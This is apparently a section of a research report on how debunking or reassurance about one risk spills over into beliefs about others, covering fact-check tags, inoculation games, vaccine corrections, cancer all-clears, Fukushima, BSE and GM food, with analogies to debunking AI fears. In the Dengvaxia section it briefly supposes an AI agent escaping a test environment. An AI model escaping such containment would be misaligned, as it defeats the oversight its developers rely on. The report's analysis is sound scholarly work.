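Corrections can also make people believe other claims more. In the implied truth effect, readers infer that a headline without a warning tag has passed a fact-check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that this inference can be reasonable.

Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers have checked 40% of them without making mistakes. Out of 100 headlines, she expects them to have tagged 20 as false. Of the 80 untagged headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to about 63%. If she thinks they have checked only 4%, the chance rises to just 51%.

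Pennycook and colleagues tested this with 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of them saw a "Disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of false headlines without tags rose to 0.229, and ratings of true headlines rose by a similar amount. Clayton and colleagues had measured an increase of about the same size for untagged false headlines, but their experiment was not precise enough to distinguish it from zero.

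In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. They asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that fact-checkers had looked at three quarters of the headlines. People who saw no labels would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines were stamped, people would have considered sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamps on some true headlines, so a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline had passed the fact-check. This group would have considered sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines.

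In both experiments, the increase in belief for untagged headlines was roughly a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones. That is a problem because fact-checkers can reach only a fraction of what circulates. If they tag 25 of 100 false headlines, and each tagged headline loses three units of belief while each of the other 75 gains one, the effects cancel out. If they tag fewer, average belief in false headlines rises. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold somewhat higher, at a third.

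Debunking some fears about AI could therefore strengthen the fears it leaves out. This would be useful if an omitted fear was well founded, such as the fear of fraud, but it would strengthen an exaggerated fear just as much. The effect is probably weak when one critic attacks one claim, because few readers will assume that the critic has checked all the others. It should be stronger when a respected institute publishes a list of ten AI myths, since readers may assume that a fear missing from the list has some basis.

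### The dispute over inoculation games

The longest debate over whether people learn to judge better or merely to doubt more is about inoculation. Several teams have built online games based on the idea. In Bad News, for example, players run an imaginary fake-news operation and learn the techniques such operations use. These games don't label particular news stories as false, so they resemble a general warning combined with training.

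Early studies found that players became better at spotting false news. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed existing data using signal detection methods and found that the players had mainly become more likely to call any news false. Like the people in the worked example, they were no better at telling true news from false.

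Later replications gave this criticism some support. Four teams repeated an experiment on the game Bad News with more true tweets than the original. The game reduced belief in false tweets in all four replications, but it reduced belief in true ones by the same or almost the same amount.

An earlier experiment with Indian headlines seemed to show that discrimination improved after the game, but participants rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards. If the second set was easier, participants would have seemed to improve even if the game had no effect. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Overall, they found no significant change in discrimination or response bias.

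In the largest analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. Stafford calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which by his count covered only eight studies.

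That is a lot more data, and it makes it unlikely that inoculation in general only increases doubt. But pooling experiments does not fix flaws in their design, such as uneven sets of headlines. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also helped create Bad News. The four replications are still a good reason to be cautious about that game in particular. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of misinformation games, cites the new meta-analysis and still treats the question as disputed.

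Feedback may matter more than the game itself. In six experiments, researchers added exercises with feedback to Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Players who received feedback became more discerning than those who didn't, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. Practice on true examples seems to teach people what they can safely believe, which they can't learn from a list of manipulation tricks.

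In an October 2026 experiment, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues taught people persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and hints of a conspiracy. To avoid making people cynical, the researchers also reminded some participants that a claim can use these strategies and still be true. The reminder is relevant to AI because a frightening tone is weak evidence against a warning. A bank, for example, may try to frighten its customers so that they take a scam seriously.

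In the experiment, 749 American adults each rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, with or without the training or the reminder. The training with the reminder did not significantly improve discernment overall. But it widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.42 points when people said they were unfamiliar with the topic, compared with 0.04 points when they knew it.

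Guo and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people cynical. But their test was designed to rule out changes in belief in true claims larger than 0.3 standard deviations, and the increases in scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States were all smaller than that. The nearly identical averages are encouraging, but ruling out a small loss of belief in true claims would take a larger experiment.

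## What do vaccine corrections and medical all-clears show?

Vaccines are a closer parallel to AI than political headlines are, because people hear both false and accurate warnings about them. The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism, but AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine did cause dangerous blood clots in rare cases. A health official who corrects the autism claim wants parents to stop believing it and still take a warning about clots seriously.

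### Correcting a myth about a vaccine

The largest of these experiments, Porter, Velez and Wood's *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (2023), tested fact-checks on 10,600 people in the summer of 2021. Participants saw false claims, such as that mRNA vaccines permanently alter people's DNA, and some then saw a fact-check. The fact-checks made beliefs about these claims more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, but had no detectable effect on general attitudes to vaccines or on intentions to get vaccinated.

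The result for attitudes is more informative than the one for intentions. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change in attitudes as small as 0.055 standard deviations, well below the increases in scepticism that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States. A change in intentions would have had to be about five times as large to be equally detectable. So if one fact-check makes people feel better about vaccines in general, the effect is probably tiny. But the fact-checks did not change beliefs about the myths by much either, which left little opportunity for a wider effect. Two weeks later, only 39% of the improvement in those beliefs remained, and even that could have been due to chance.

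*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015), an earlier American experiment, surveyed 1,000 adults in October 2012, 43% of whom thought the flu vaccine could give people the flu. A third of the participants read a correction taken almost word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Another third read about the dangers of flu, which had no measurable effect, and the rest read nothing. The researchers analyzed the quarter of participants most worried about vaccine side effects separately from everyone else.

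| | Read nothing | Read the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried people who believed the vaccine can cause flu | 39% | 27% |
| Most worried people who believed the vaccine can cause flu | 70% | 51% |
| Less worried people who thought the vaccine unsafe | 9% | 5% |
| Most worried people who said they were likely to get vaccinated | 46% | 27% |

The most worried people accepted the correction but then became less willing to have the vaccine. Nyhan and Reifler infer that these people thought of other concerns to preserve their overall opinion. If so, a worried person who loses one reason to worry may look for others, some of which may be no better. Critics of AI hype rarely consider spillover in this direction.

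At most about 80 of the most worried people read the correction, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The researchers did not ask participants what other concerns came to mind, and so many of the worried people dropped out of a follow-up survey that it could not show whether the effect lasted. But an earlier experiment on the autism myth found the same pattern among the parents who were least favourable to vaccines. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that a myth may result from a general dislike of vaccines rather than cause it, in which case correcting myths one at a time will not reduce the dislike. Similarly, someone who dislikes AI because it threatens her job may stop believing a claim about extinction without liking AI any better.

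The drop from 9% to 5% among less worried people is closer to the spillover this report is mainly about. They had read only that the vaccine cannot cause flu, and fewer of them called it unsafe. That is reasonable unless they also stopped believing in a real side effect, and the survey did not measure belief in any.

### Did corrections backfire?

Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, reported that correcting vaccine myths made people believe them more. They gave some students in Edinburgh and Naples a booklet that set ten myths beside ten facts. A week later, these students believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines cause autism and serious side effects, and they were less inclined to vaccinate a future child. This may be because repeating the myths made them more familiar, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar.

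The experiment divided only 120 students among four groups and measured each outcome with a single question. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated it with 380 people in Britain and seven questions for each outcome. They also added a group that read the myths labelled as myths but without any explanation, which should have been the version most likely to backfire. No version backfired, either immediately or after a week, and the myths-and-facts version reduced false beliefs. Porter and colleagues found no backfiring in any of their ten countries either, so the original result was probably a fluke.

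A backfire is a change in the belief that the correction addressed, so its absence doesn't rule out spillover. The questions about side effects come closer to testing for spillover, but the answers are ambiguous. Both teams asked how likely children are to suffer serious side effects from the MMR vaccine, and treated a higher rating as a misconception. The right answer is "very unlikely", because serious side effects are rare but do occur. Someone who wrongly thinks they never occur would give the same answer. A correction that lowers the rating may therefore have made people better informed or merely less worried.

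None of these experiments was designed to test whether correcting a vaccine myth makes people doubt a true side effect. A researcher could test this by correcting the claim about DNA and then asking people about the blood clots and, for comparison, invented side effects. If belief in both fell equally, the correction would not have made people better at telling real side effects from invented ones.

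The closest thing to such a test comes from the Zika epidemic in Brazil, when rumours blamed vaccines and larvicides (chemicals that kill mosquito larvae) for microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. Nyhan and other researchers gave Brazilians information that countered myths about Zika. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) reports that the information failed to reduce belief in the myths and made people's other beliefs about the disease less accurate. Nyhan told Science Friday that the result surprised the team and that they repeated the survey to check it.

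This is evidence of harmful spillover, and it fits the idea that a correction can make people unsure of everything they have heard about a subject. Like AI, Zika was a new threat, so few people probably had settled beliefs about it. But the corrections did not reduce belief in the claims they targeted. A persuasive correction might do less damage if it shows people which claim to doubt, as "Rated false" tags on headlines do, or more damage if people generalise from a claim only once they are convinced it is false.

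### Reassurance that plays down a drawback

When a useful vaccine has a real drawback, health officials may be tempted to keep quiet about it in case people refuse the vaccine. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested whether that works by comparing messages that openly described a vaccine's drawbacks with vague, reassuring ones. The study had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

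Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Some of that drop in willingness was surely reasonable, since a vaccine with drawbacks is less attractive than one without. The vague messages did not make people any more willing to be vaccinated, and they reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The loss of willingness also depends on how officials present the risk. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain. Adding the words "very low risk" beside the figure for a side effect raised willingness to be vaccinated by 3.0 percentage points, and a comparison with the risk of dying in a road accident raised it by 2.4 points. A bare number evidently leaves some people more frightened than they need to be, and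 an expert can reduce that fear without hiding the risk.

Participants in Petersen's experiments never learned that the vague messages had misled them. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) included a correction. In November 2020, when the public still knew little about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government official making an announcement. For half of the participants, the official confirmed that a vaccine was 60% effective and promised that it would let the government lift restrictions. For the others, the official gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was nearer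 40%.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of about a third of a standard deviation on each measure. Both officials had been wrong, since 40% is outside even the range of 50% to 70% given by the one who admitted uncertainty.

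The announcements differed in several ways, so the explanation or the more cautious promise about restrictions, rather than the range, could have made the difference. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed too. Batteux and colleagues cite one study in which forecasters who had expressed uncertainty kept more credibility after a terrorist attack, and another, on geological hazards, that found no such benefit. Still, if an AI danger turns out to be real, an expert who called it impossible would probably lose more trust than one who called it unlikely.

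Expressing more uncertainty than the evidence supports also causes problems. In 2025 the CDC replaced a statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one that studies had not ruled out a link. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get recommended vaccinations, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. They also trusted the CDC less and were more willing to accept conspiracy theories. The effects were similar regardless of people's politics.

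In this experiment, doubt about one supposed harm affected people's view of vaccines in general. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers recommend that officials state uncertainty in proportion to the evidence rather than hide it. That is easier to do for the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers have studied extensively, than for the risk of extinction by AI, where experts disagree about how strong the evidence is.

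### The Dengvaxia case

Distrust of one vaccine can also spread to others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Most of those blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt key information was missing. People are not always right about what changed their minds, and the survey covered only people who were already hesitant, but the Philippines provides an example on a national scale.

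In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a vaccine against dengue, a common and sometimes fatal disease spread by mosquitoes. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* recounts that the vaccine's maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced in November 2017 that it could increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had dengue before they were vaccinated. The government suspended the programme, but over 830,000 children had already received at least one dose.

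Most of the vaccinated children were not in the group at risk. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of children in the target areas had already had dengue, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 165,000 vaccinated children at risk. The vaccine only partly protected the others, so some were bound to catch dengue anyway. Much of the public and the media still blamed the vaccine whenever a vaccinated child fell seriously ill or died of dengue.

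Heidi Larson studies confidence in vaccines at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. In 2018, her team asked 1,500 Filipinos about vaccines in general and compared their answers with those from 2015, before the scare.

| Share who strongly agreed | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

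These drops are enormous, but they are easy to misread because the table leaves out people who merely agreed. VOA reported that only one in five people now believed vaccines were safe, when one in five *strongly agreed* that they were. When the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* counts everyone who agreed, the share who thought vaccines safe was 98% in 2015 and 83% in 2022. Some of the difference between these two sets of figures must be recovery, but some of it comes from which answers the researchers counted.

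The consequences included a steep fall in general vaccination rates, which helped measles and polio to spread, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Confidence seemed to be recovering by 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic and a strict vaccine mandate brought new difficulties. By 2022, 71% of Filipinos agreed that vaccines are important for children, down from 99% in 2015.

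It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to misplaced reassurance, because there was no comparison group that went through the same politics without the earlier assurances. Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, held discussions with 41 people in Quezon City two months after the announcement. The parents regretted vaccinating their children, had lost trust in public institutions and criticised how officials had communicated with them. But Larson told VOA that politicians also used the scandal to attack the previous government, and false reports added to the panic.

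The Dengvaxia news was a true warning rather than a debunking, and it made people worry about more things than it should have. It resembles what might happen with AI after a debunker turns out to be wrong. Suppose a well-known expert assures people that AI agents cannot escape from a test environment, and then one does. The evidence from the Philippines suggests that people may stop believing the expert's other reassurances, including the correct ones, and that exaggerated fears may come back stronger.

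### After a medical all-clear

Doctors often have to tell patients that they don't have the disease they feared. More than 80% of patients investigated for suspected cancer turn out not to have it. If an all-clear for one symptom makes patients ignore the next, some will have cancer diagnosed too late.

Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, reviewed 19 studies on this question. Fourteen used interviews, three used quantitative data and two used both. Half had 45 participants or fewer. Six studies scored 100% for quality, three scored 75%, eight scored 50% to 55% and two scored 25%. These scores are based on the standards for each study's own method, so even a perfect score for an interview study is little evidence of how common delay is.

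Many patients said the first result had reassured them too much. They assumed a new or returning symptom had the same harmless cause as the old one. One woman who had had four benign biopsies said, "The more biopsies I had, the less concerned I was". In an Australian survey of 3,005 women, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a breast lump was having already seen one about it, though only 15.7% gave that reason. Among 155 patients with head and neck cancer whose doctors had at first found nothing serious, half waited more than three weeks before going back and a tenth waited more than four months.

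An all-clear can be a good reason to worry less. At one British hospital, doctors found bowel cancer in 10% of patients after a first urgent referral and in 5% after a second. It is therefore reasonable for a patient to be about half as worried the second time, but not to avoid seeing a doctor. With breast lumps, worrying even slightly less can be a mistake. Women whose biopsy shows a benign lump can have two to three times the usual risk of developing breast cancer later, although the risk is still low, at around 2% over seven years.

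Other patients delayed going back even though they were still worried, because they felt the doctor had dismissed them the first time and were afraid of looking foolish or like hypochondriacs. One woman with breast cancer remembered being "kind of laughed at" over identical symptoms more than 20 years earlier. Renzi and colleagues call this undersupport. It differs from the explanations based on trust, feelings or counterarguments because it makes patients less willing to mention a danger but may not change their belief about it. A survey that measured only worry would miss this effect.

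The same thing could happen to people who warn about AI. An engineer whose colleagues mocked her for a mistaken warning about a rogue model might keep quiet when she later notices a real security flaw, even though she is as concerned as ever. The effect would depend more on how people corrected her than on what they said. Bowel cancer patients whose doctors had not discussed what to do next waited an average of 8.2 months for a diagnosis, compared with 3.4 months for the others.

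Figures like that one are weaker evidence than they look. Time to diagnosis includes mistakes and delays by doctors as well as by patients, and a missed cancer takes longer to diagnose almost by definition. More importantly, most of the studies relied on interviews with people who already knew they had cancer, so patients who went back promptly after an all-clear, or who never developed cancer, are largely missing. The interviewees may also have preferred to blame a doctor's reassurance for a delay they felt guilty about.

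To get around this, Renzi, Whitaker and colleagues (2016), in *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, interviewed 62 people in England aged 50 or over who currently had a possible cancer symptom and no history of cancer. Nearly all had recently been given an all-clear, and 42% had waited at least three months before seeking help. They gave the same two explanations. The interviewers avoided mentioning cancer but told participants that some people wait after an investigation and asked whether they had experienced something similar, which may have encouraged that answer. In a few cases, an earlier all-clear had prompted people to seek help sooner.

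Better evidence on behaviour comes from studies that followed women after a benign breast biopsy and asked how often they examined their own breasts. Women who had found the lump themselves tended to check less often afterwards, while women whose lump was found by a doctor or a scan tended to check more often. Reassurance alone can't explain the difference, because both groups received good news. Perhaps the women who found their own lumps lost confidence in their ability to recognise danger. If so, debunking an AI fear may discourage the people who raised the alarm more than those who only heard it.

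## What did official reassurance do in the cases of nuclear power, beef and GM food?

Reassurance can also change the behaviour of the officials who give it. Once they have promised that a technology is safe, they have a reason to avoid anything that looks like preparing for an accident, because it would contradict the promise. This can put the public in more danger even if nobody's beliefs change. A survey of the people being reassured would miss this effect, and the best evidence for it comes from public inquiries into disasters.

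### Japan's promise of absolute safety

On March 11, 2011, a huge earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so the operators could not cool the reactors properly. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, was badly unprepared.

The cabinet, the parliament, TEPCO and an independent foundation led by Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, each set up an inquiry into the Fukushima accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compared the results. The three inquiries other than TEPCO's concluded that better preparation could have prevented the accident and that the industry or its regulators had been far too sure that their plants were safe.

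This certainty began as an answer to public fear. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and more than 30 million people, over a third of Japan's population, signed a petition against nuclear weapons. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) describes how business leaders and officials who wanted nuclear power responded with media campaigns about its benefits and safety.

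Some people mistakenly feared that a nuclear power station could explode like the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. An engineer could have explained why it couldn't, but the public was given a much broader reassurance that severe accidents were practically inconceivable in Japan. When reactors failed at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the industry's supporters dismissed the accidents as irrelevant, saying that Japanese technology was better.

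Benedict explains that the promise made power companies reluctant to make safety improvements and even led them to conceal problems. Strengthening a plant or holding an accident drill would have meant admitting that the plant had not been perfectly safe before, and the companies thought this would turn the public against nuclear power.

In a lecture at Harvard, Funabashi said that engineers had designed robots that could withstand radiation and work inside a damaged plant, but no utility wanted them. Buying one "would give the impression that existing nuclear facilities were not 100 percent safe", he said, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes*.

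Regulators had the same worry. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its guidelines for nuclear emergencies to match new international standards. According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), the revision was held back because officials had repeatedly told residents that nuclear power was safe and feared that extra protective measures would now alarm them. They also feared that residents would then become alarmed about a separate plan to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. They were still revising the guidelines when the tsunami struck.

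In a third example, TEPCO's own simulations suggested in 2008 that a tsunami could reach about 16 metres (52 feet). The main buildings stood only 10 metres above the sea, and in 2011 the water rose to about 14 metres. TEPCO could afford higher sea walls, but according to Benedict one of its managers observed that spoiling the view for the sake of safety might lead local people to ask questions about the plant, and the company did nothing. The walls would have taken about four years to build, so they probably would not have been finished by March 2011 even if work had started at once. Quicker measures, such as making the emergency generator rooms watertight, might have helped more.

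People who lived near the plant were unprepared too. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry received 10,633 replies to a survey of evacuated households. Fewer than 15% said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10% said anyone had told them an accident was possible. When the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave, only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident. Many left with almost nothing because they expected to be home within days. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications related to the evacuation.

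### Was the promise to blame?

The inquiries agree that Japan was unprepared but disagree about why. They also disagree about what damaged the reactors.

| Inquiry | What damaged the plant | Why nobody was prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Most likely the tsunami alone | Mainly TEPCO's failures, along with a "myth of safety" |
| Parliament | The tsunami, and possibly the earthquake | Collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government |
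| Independent | The tsunami; earthquake damage unlikely | The safety myth, and regulators who were weak and had unclear duties |
| TEPCO | The tsunami alone | Nobody could have anticipated such a large wave |

Whether the earthquake caused damage affects how regulators judge the risks of other reactors and set safety standards. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry suspected that TEPCO blamed the tsunami because a tsunami was easier to call unexpected. But radiation kept all the investigators away from the equipment that could have settled the question.

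The disagreement about preparation is more important for spillover. The independent inquiry centred its account on the safety myth, which it traced back to the 1950s. The cabinet's inquiry mentioned the myth but, as Lukner and Sakaki point out, didn't explain where it came from. The parliamentary inquiry didn't use the term and gave more weight to money and power.

It had plenty of evidence for that. TEPCO fought new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The agency told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of electricity at a plant, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. But companies in many other industries also resist expensive regulations, whether or not they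 have promised absolute safety.

The two explanations overlap, however. The parliamentary inquiry also found that regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. A new rule would have given opponents an argument in court that the existing plants were dangerous. Because of that commitment, safety measures carried a legal risk for the companies on top of the price of the equipment. TEPCO's list of risks for discussion at management meetings included a loss of public trust but never a severe accident. The company said this was because another department dealt with nuclear safety.

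The best evidence that the promise itself did harm comes from decisions whose stated reason was to avoid alarming people, as with the robots and the emergency guidelines. But the story about the robots calls for some caution, because it comes from Funabashi, whose inquiry had the least access to TEPCO. The company's top executives refused to give the inquiry interviews or documents. Funabashi also thought that strong anti-nuclear feeling had forced the utilities to present their plants as completely safe. If he is right, public fear was partly to blame, because it made it hard for companies to admit any risk. But the utilities also had a lot of money at stake, so they may have had more choice than he suggests.

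It is also unclear how many people in the industry believed the promise. Benedict thinks that the companies and regulators came to accept it as true. The cabinet's inquiry found that the safety agency was convinced that an accident could not damage a reactor's containment vessel in Japan. Yet TEPCO and the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Some people were probably sincere, and others unwilling to contradict what everyone had been saying in public. An expert who wanted to correct the error would have had to give the sincere believers better evidence about tsunamis, and give those who already had that evidence a way to act on it without appearing to have lied.

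### Reassurance after the meltdown

While the accident was still unfolding, the government again tried to calm people. Its chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, repeatedly said the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. This was probably accurate for most people. Among about 14,000 residents of three places with relatively high radiation, only 0.7% received an external dose in the first four months of at least 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan.

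But the National Diet of Japan's inquiry criticised Edano for giving no evidence and for failing to explain why people had to evacuate if there was no danger. His vague statement frightened some people who were fairly safe. A resident of Minamisoma, who had been told to stay indoors, wrote that hearing it on television made people "even more afraid". People who hear that there is no *immediate* effect naturally wonder about later ones. The same statement reassured some people who should have left, in the village of Iitate, where radiation levels were high and residents did not receive an evacuation order until April 22.

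By then, many people had also stopped giving officials the benefit of the doubt. A few weeks after the accident, the Nuclear Safety Commission published an estimate of where the radioactive plume had gone. Scientists had worked it out afterwards from monitoring data, but the public wrongly believed that officials had kept it secret during the accident, and people were angry. Benedict describes a cycle in which promoters of nuclear power promise too much, the public treats any leak as a broken promise, and the promoters respond with stronger promises or concealment. That cycle helps explain why people found concealment plausible in this case.

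*Creating the "shape of this country"*, Suzuki's conclusion to a ten-year follow-up to the independent inquiry, argues that Japan has created a new safety myth. After the accident, a new, more independent regulator wrote rules that people often call the strictest in the world. Suzuki compares them to homework, because the regulator sets a list of tasks and a company that completes them gets a pass. The public then assumes that someone has thought of every danger, and the company has little reason to look for dangers not on the list. Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the companies work out how to achieve it.

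This is a useful warning, but "new safety myth" is an overstatement. Suzuki acknowledges that the new rules, contrary to the old promise, assume that accidents can happen and that residents may have to evacuate. His remedy also depends on closer discussion between the regulator and the companies. The parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on their closeness, although Suzuki points out that Japan's financial regulator talks to banks without being captured by them.

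### "British beef is safe"

In Britain, officials reassured the public about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. At first nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

Some civil servants worried early on that BSE might affect human health. In a speech to MPs about the findings of Lord Phillips's public inquiry, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said that ministers had known of these concerns from February 24, 1988 and had not shared them with the public (Hansard, 2001). Brown was a Labour minister describing the conduct of a Conservative government, so he had no reason to be gentle, but he kept to what Phillips had found.

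In February 1989 an expert group chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers and officials often repeated the reassurance without the warning. Vets later found a similar disease in a cat, which suggested that BSE could pass from cattle to other species. After that finding, in May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

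On March 20, 1996, the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Within a week, the European Union banned exports of British beef.

The next government set up the Phillips Inquiry on December 22, 1997, and the inquiry reported in October 2000. According to the Health Foundation's summary, *BSE outbreak* (2000), the inquiry found that the government had not lied to the public about BSE. Ministers had thought the risk to people was remote and wanted to avoid an overreaction. But the inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left people feeling betrayed.

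The finding that nobody lied makes the beef case more relevant to AI, because most experts who debunk AI fears presumably believe what they say. In 1989 it was reasonable to say that the risk appeared remote, but calling beef safe went beyond the evidence. An expert who shortens "unlikely, but we can't rule it out" to "safe" may not notice that the claim has changed.

Reassurance seems to have weakened precautions in Britain as well. Starting in 1989, the government took sensible steps to keep the most dangerous parts of cattle out of human food. Phillips found that people did not always carry out these measures rigorously, partly because many did not believe that BSE threatened human life. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard ministers say that beef is safe has little reason to be meticulous about removing every piece of spinal cord. In Japan the promise discouraged people from adopting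 precautions at all, whereas the British government adopted them and then told everyone, in effect, that they hardly mattered. Here too there was a rival explanation, since Phillips said that a political desire for deregulation had made the enforcement failures worse, as Hansard records.

Public trust fell after March 20, 1996, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the earlier reassurance. Phillips concluded that the public had lost confidence in what the government said about risk. Yet the news that beef had probably killed people would have shaken trust even in a government that had been frank about the uncertainty. In an experiment on vaccine announcements by Batteux and colleagues, bad news reduced trust in a cautious official and reduced it further in a confident one, which suggests that bad news and earlier overconfidence can both damage trust.

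Some of the fears that followed were exaggerated. In 2000 one group of scientists calculated that, in the worst case, the new disease would kill 136,000 people. So far it has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom. The ministers were still wrong to tell people that beef would not harm anyone. Their assurances also left officials without the credibility they needed to tell people, correctly, that the worst predictions were unlikely to come true.

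### Safe to eat, but what about the weeds?

Genetically modified (GM) crops differ from the other two cases because the main reassurance about them has held up well. In their 2016 research review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Farmers who grow crops engineered to survive a herbicide tend to use it repeatedly, and the weeds that survive it multiply. Critics also object that a few companies control much of the world's seed.

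Someone who learns that GM food is safe to eat has learned nothing about how GM crops affect weeds or corporate power, so this gives her no reason to worry less about those. People fear that debunking AI doom will cause the same unjustified drop in concern about other AI risks.

The message tested most often in experiments is that scientists overwhelmingly agree GM food is safe. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on messages about scientific agreement on climate change, GM food and vaccines. The messages changed people's estimates of how far scientists agree by about 0.55 standard deviations, but their own beliefs about the facts by only about 0.12. The results for GM food were similar to those for climate change. A message that barely changes the belief it targets is unlikely to have a large effect on concern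 about weeds or seed companies, though it could have a small one.

Labels may calm people more than arguments do. In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Critics of labeling laws had argued that shoppers would read the labels as warnings and become more afraid.

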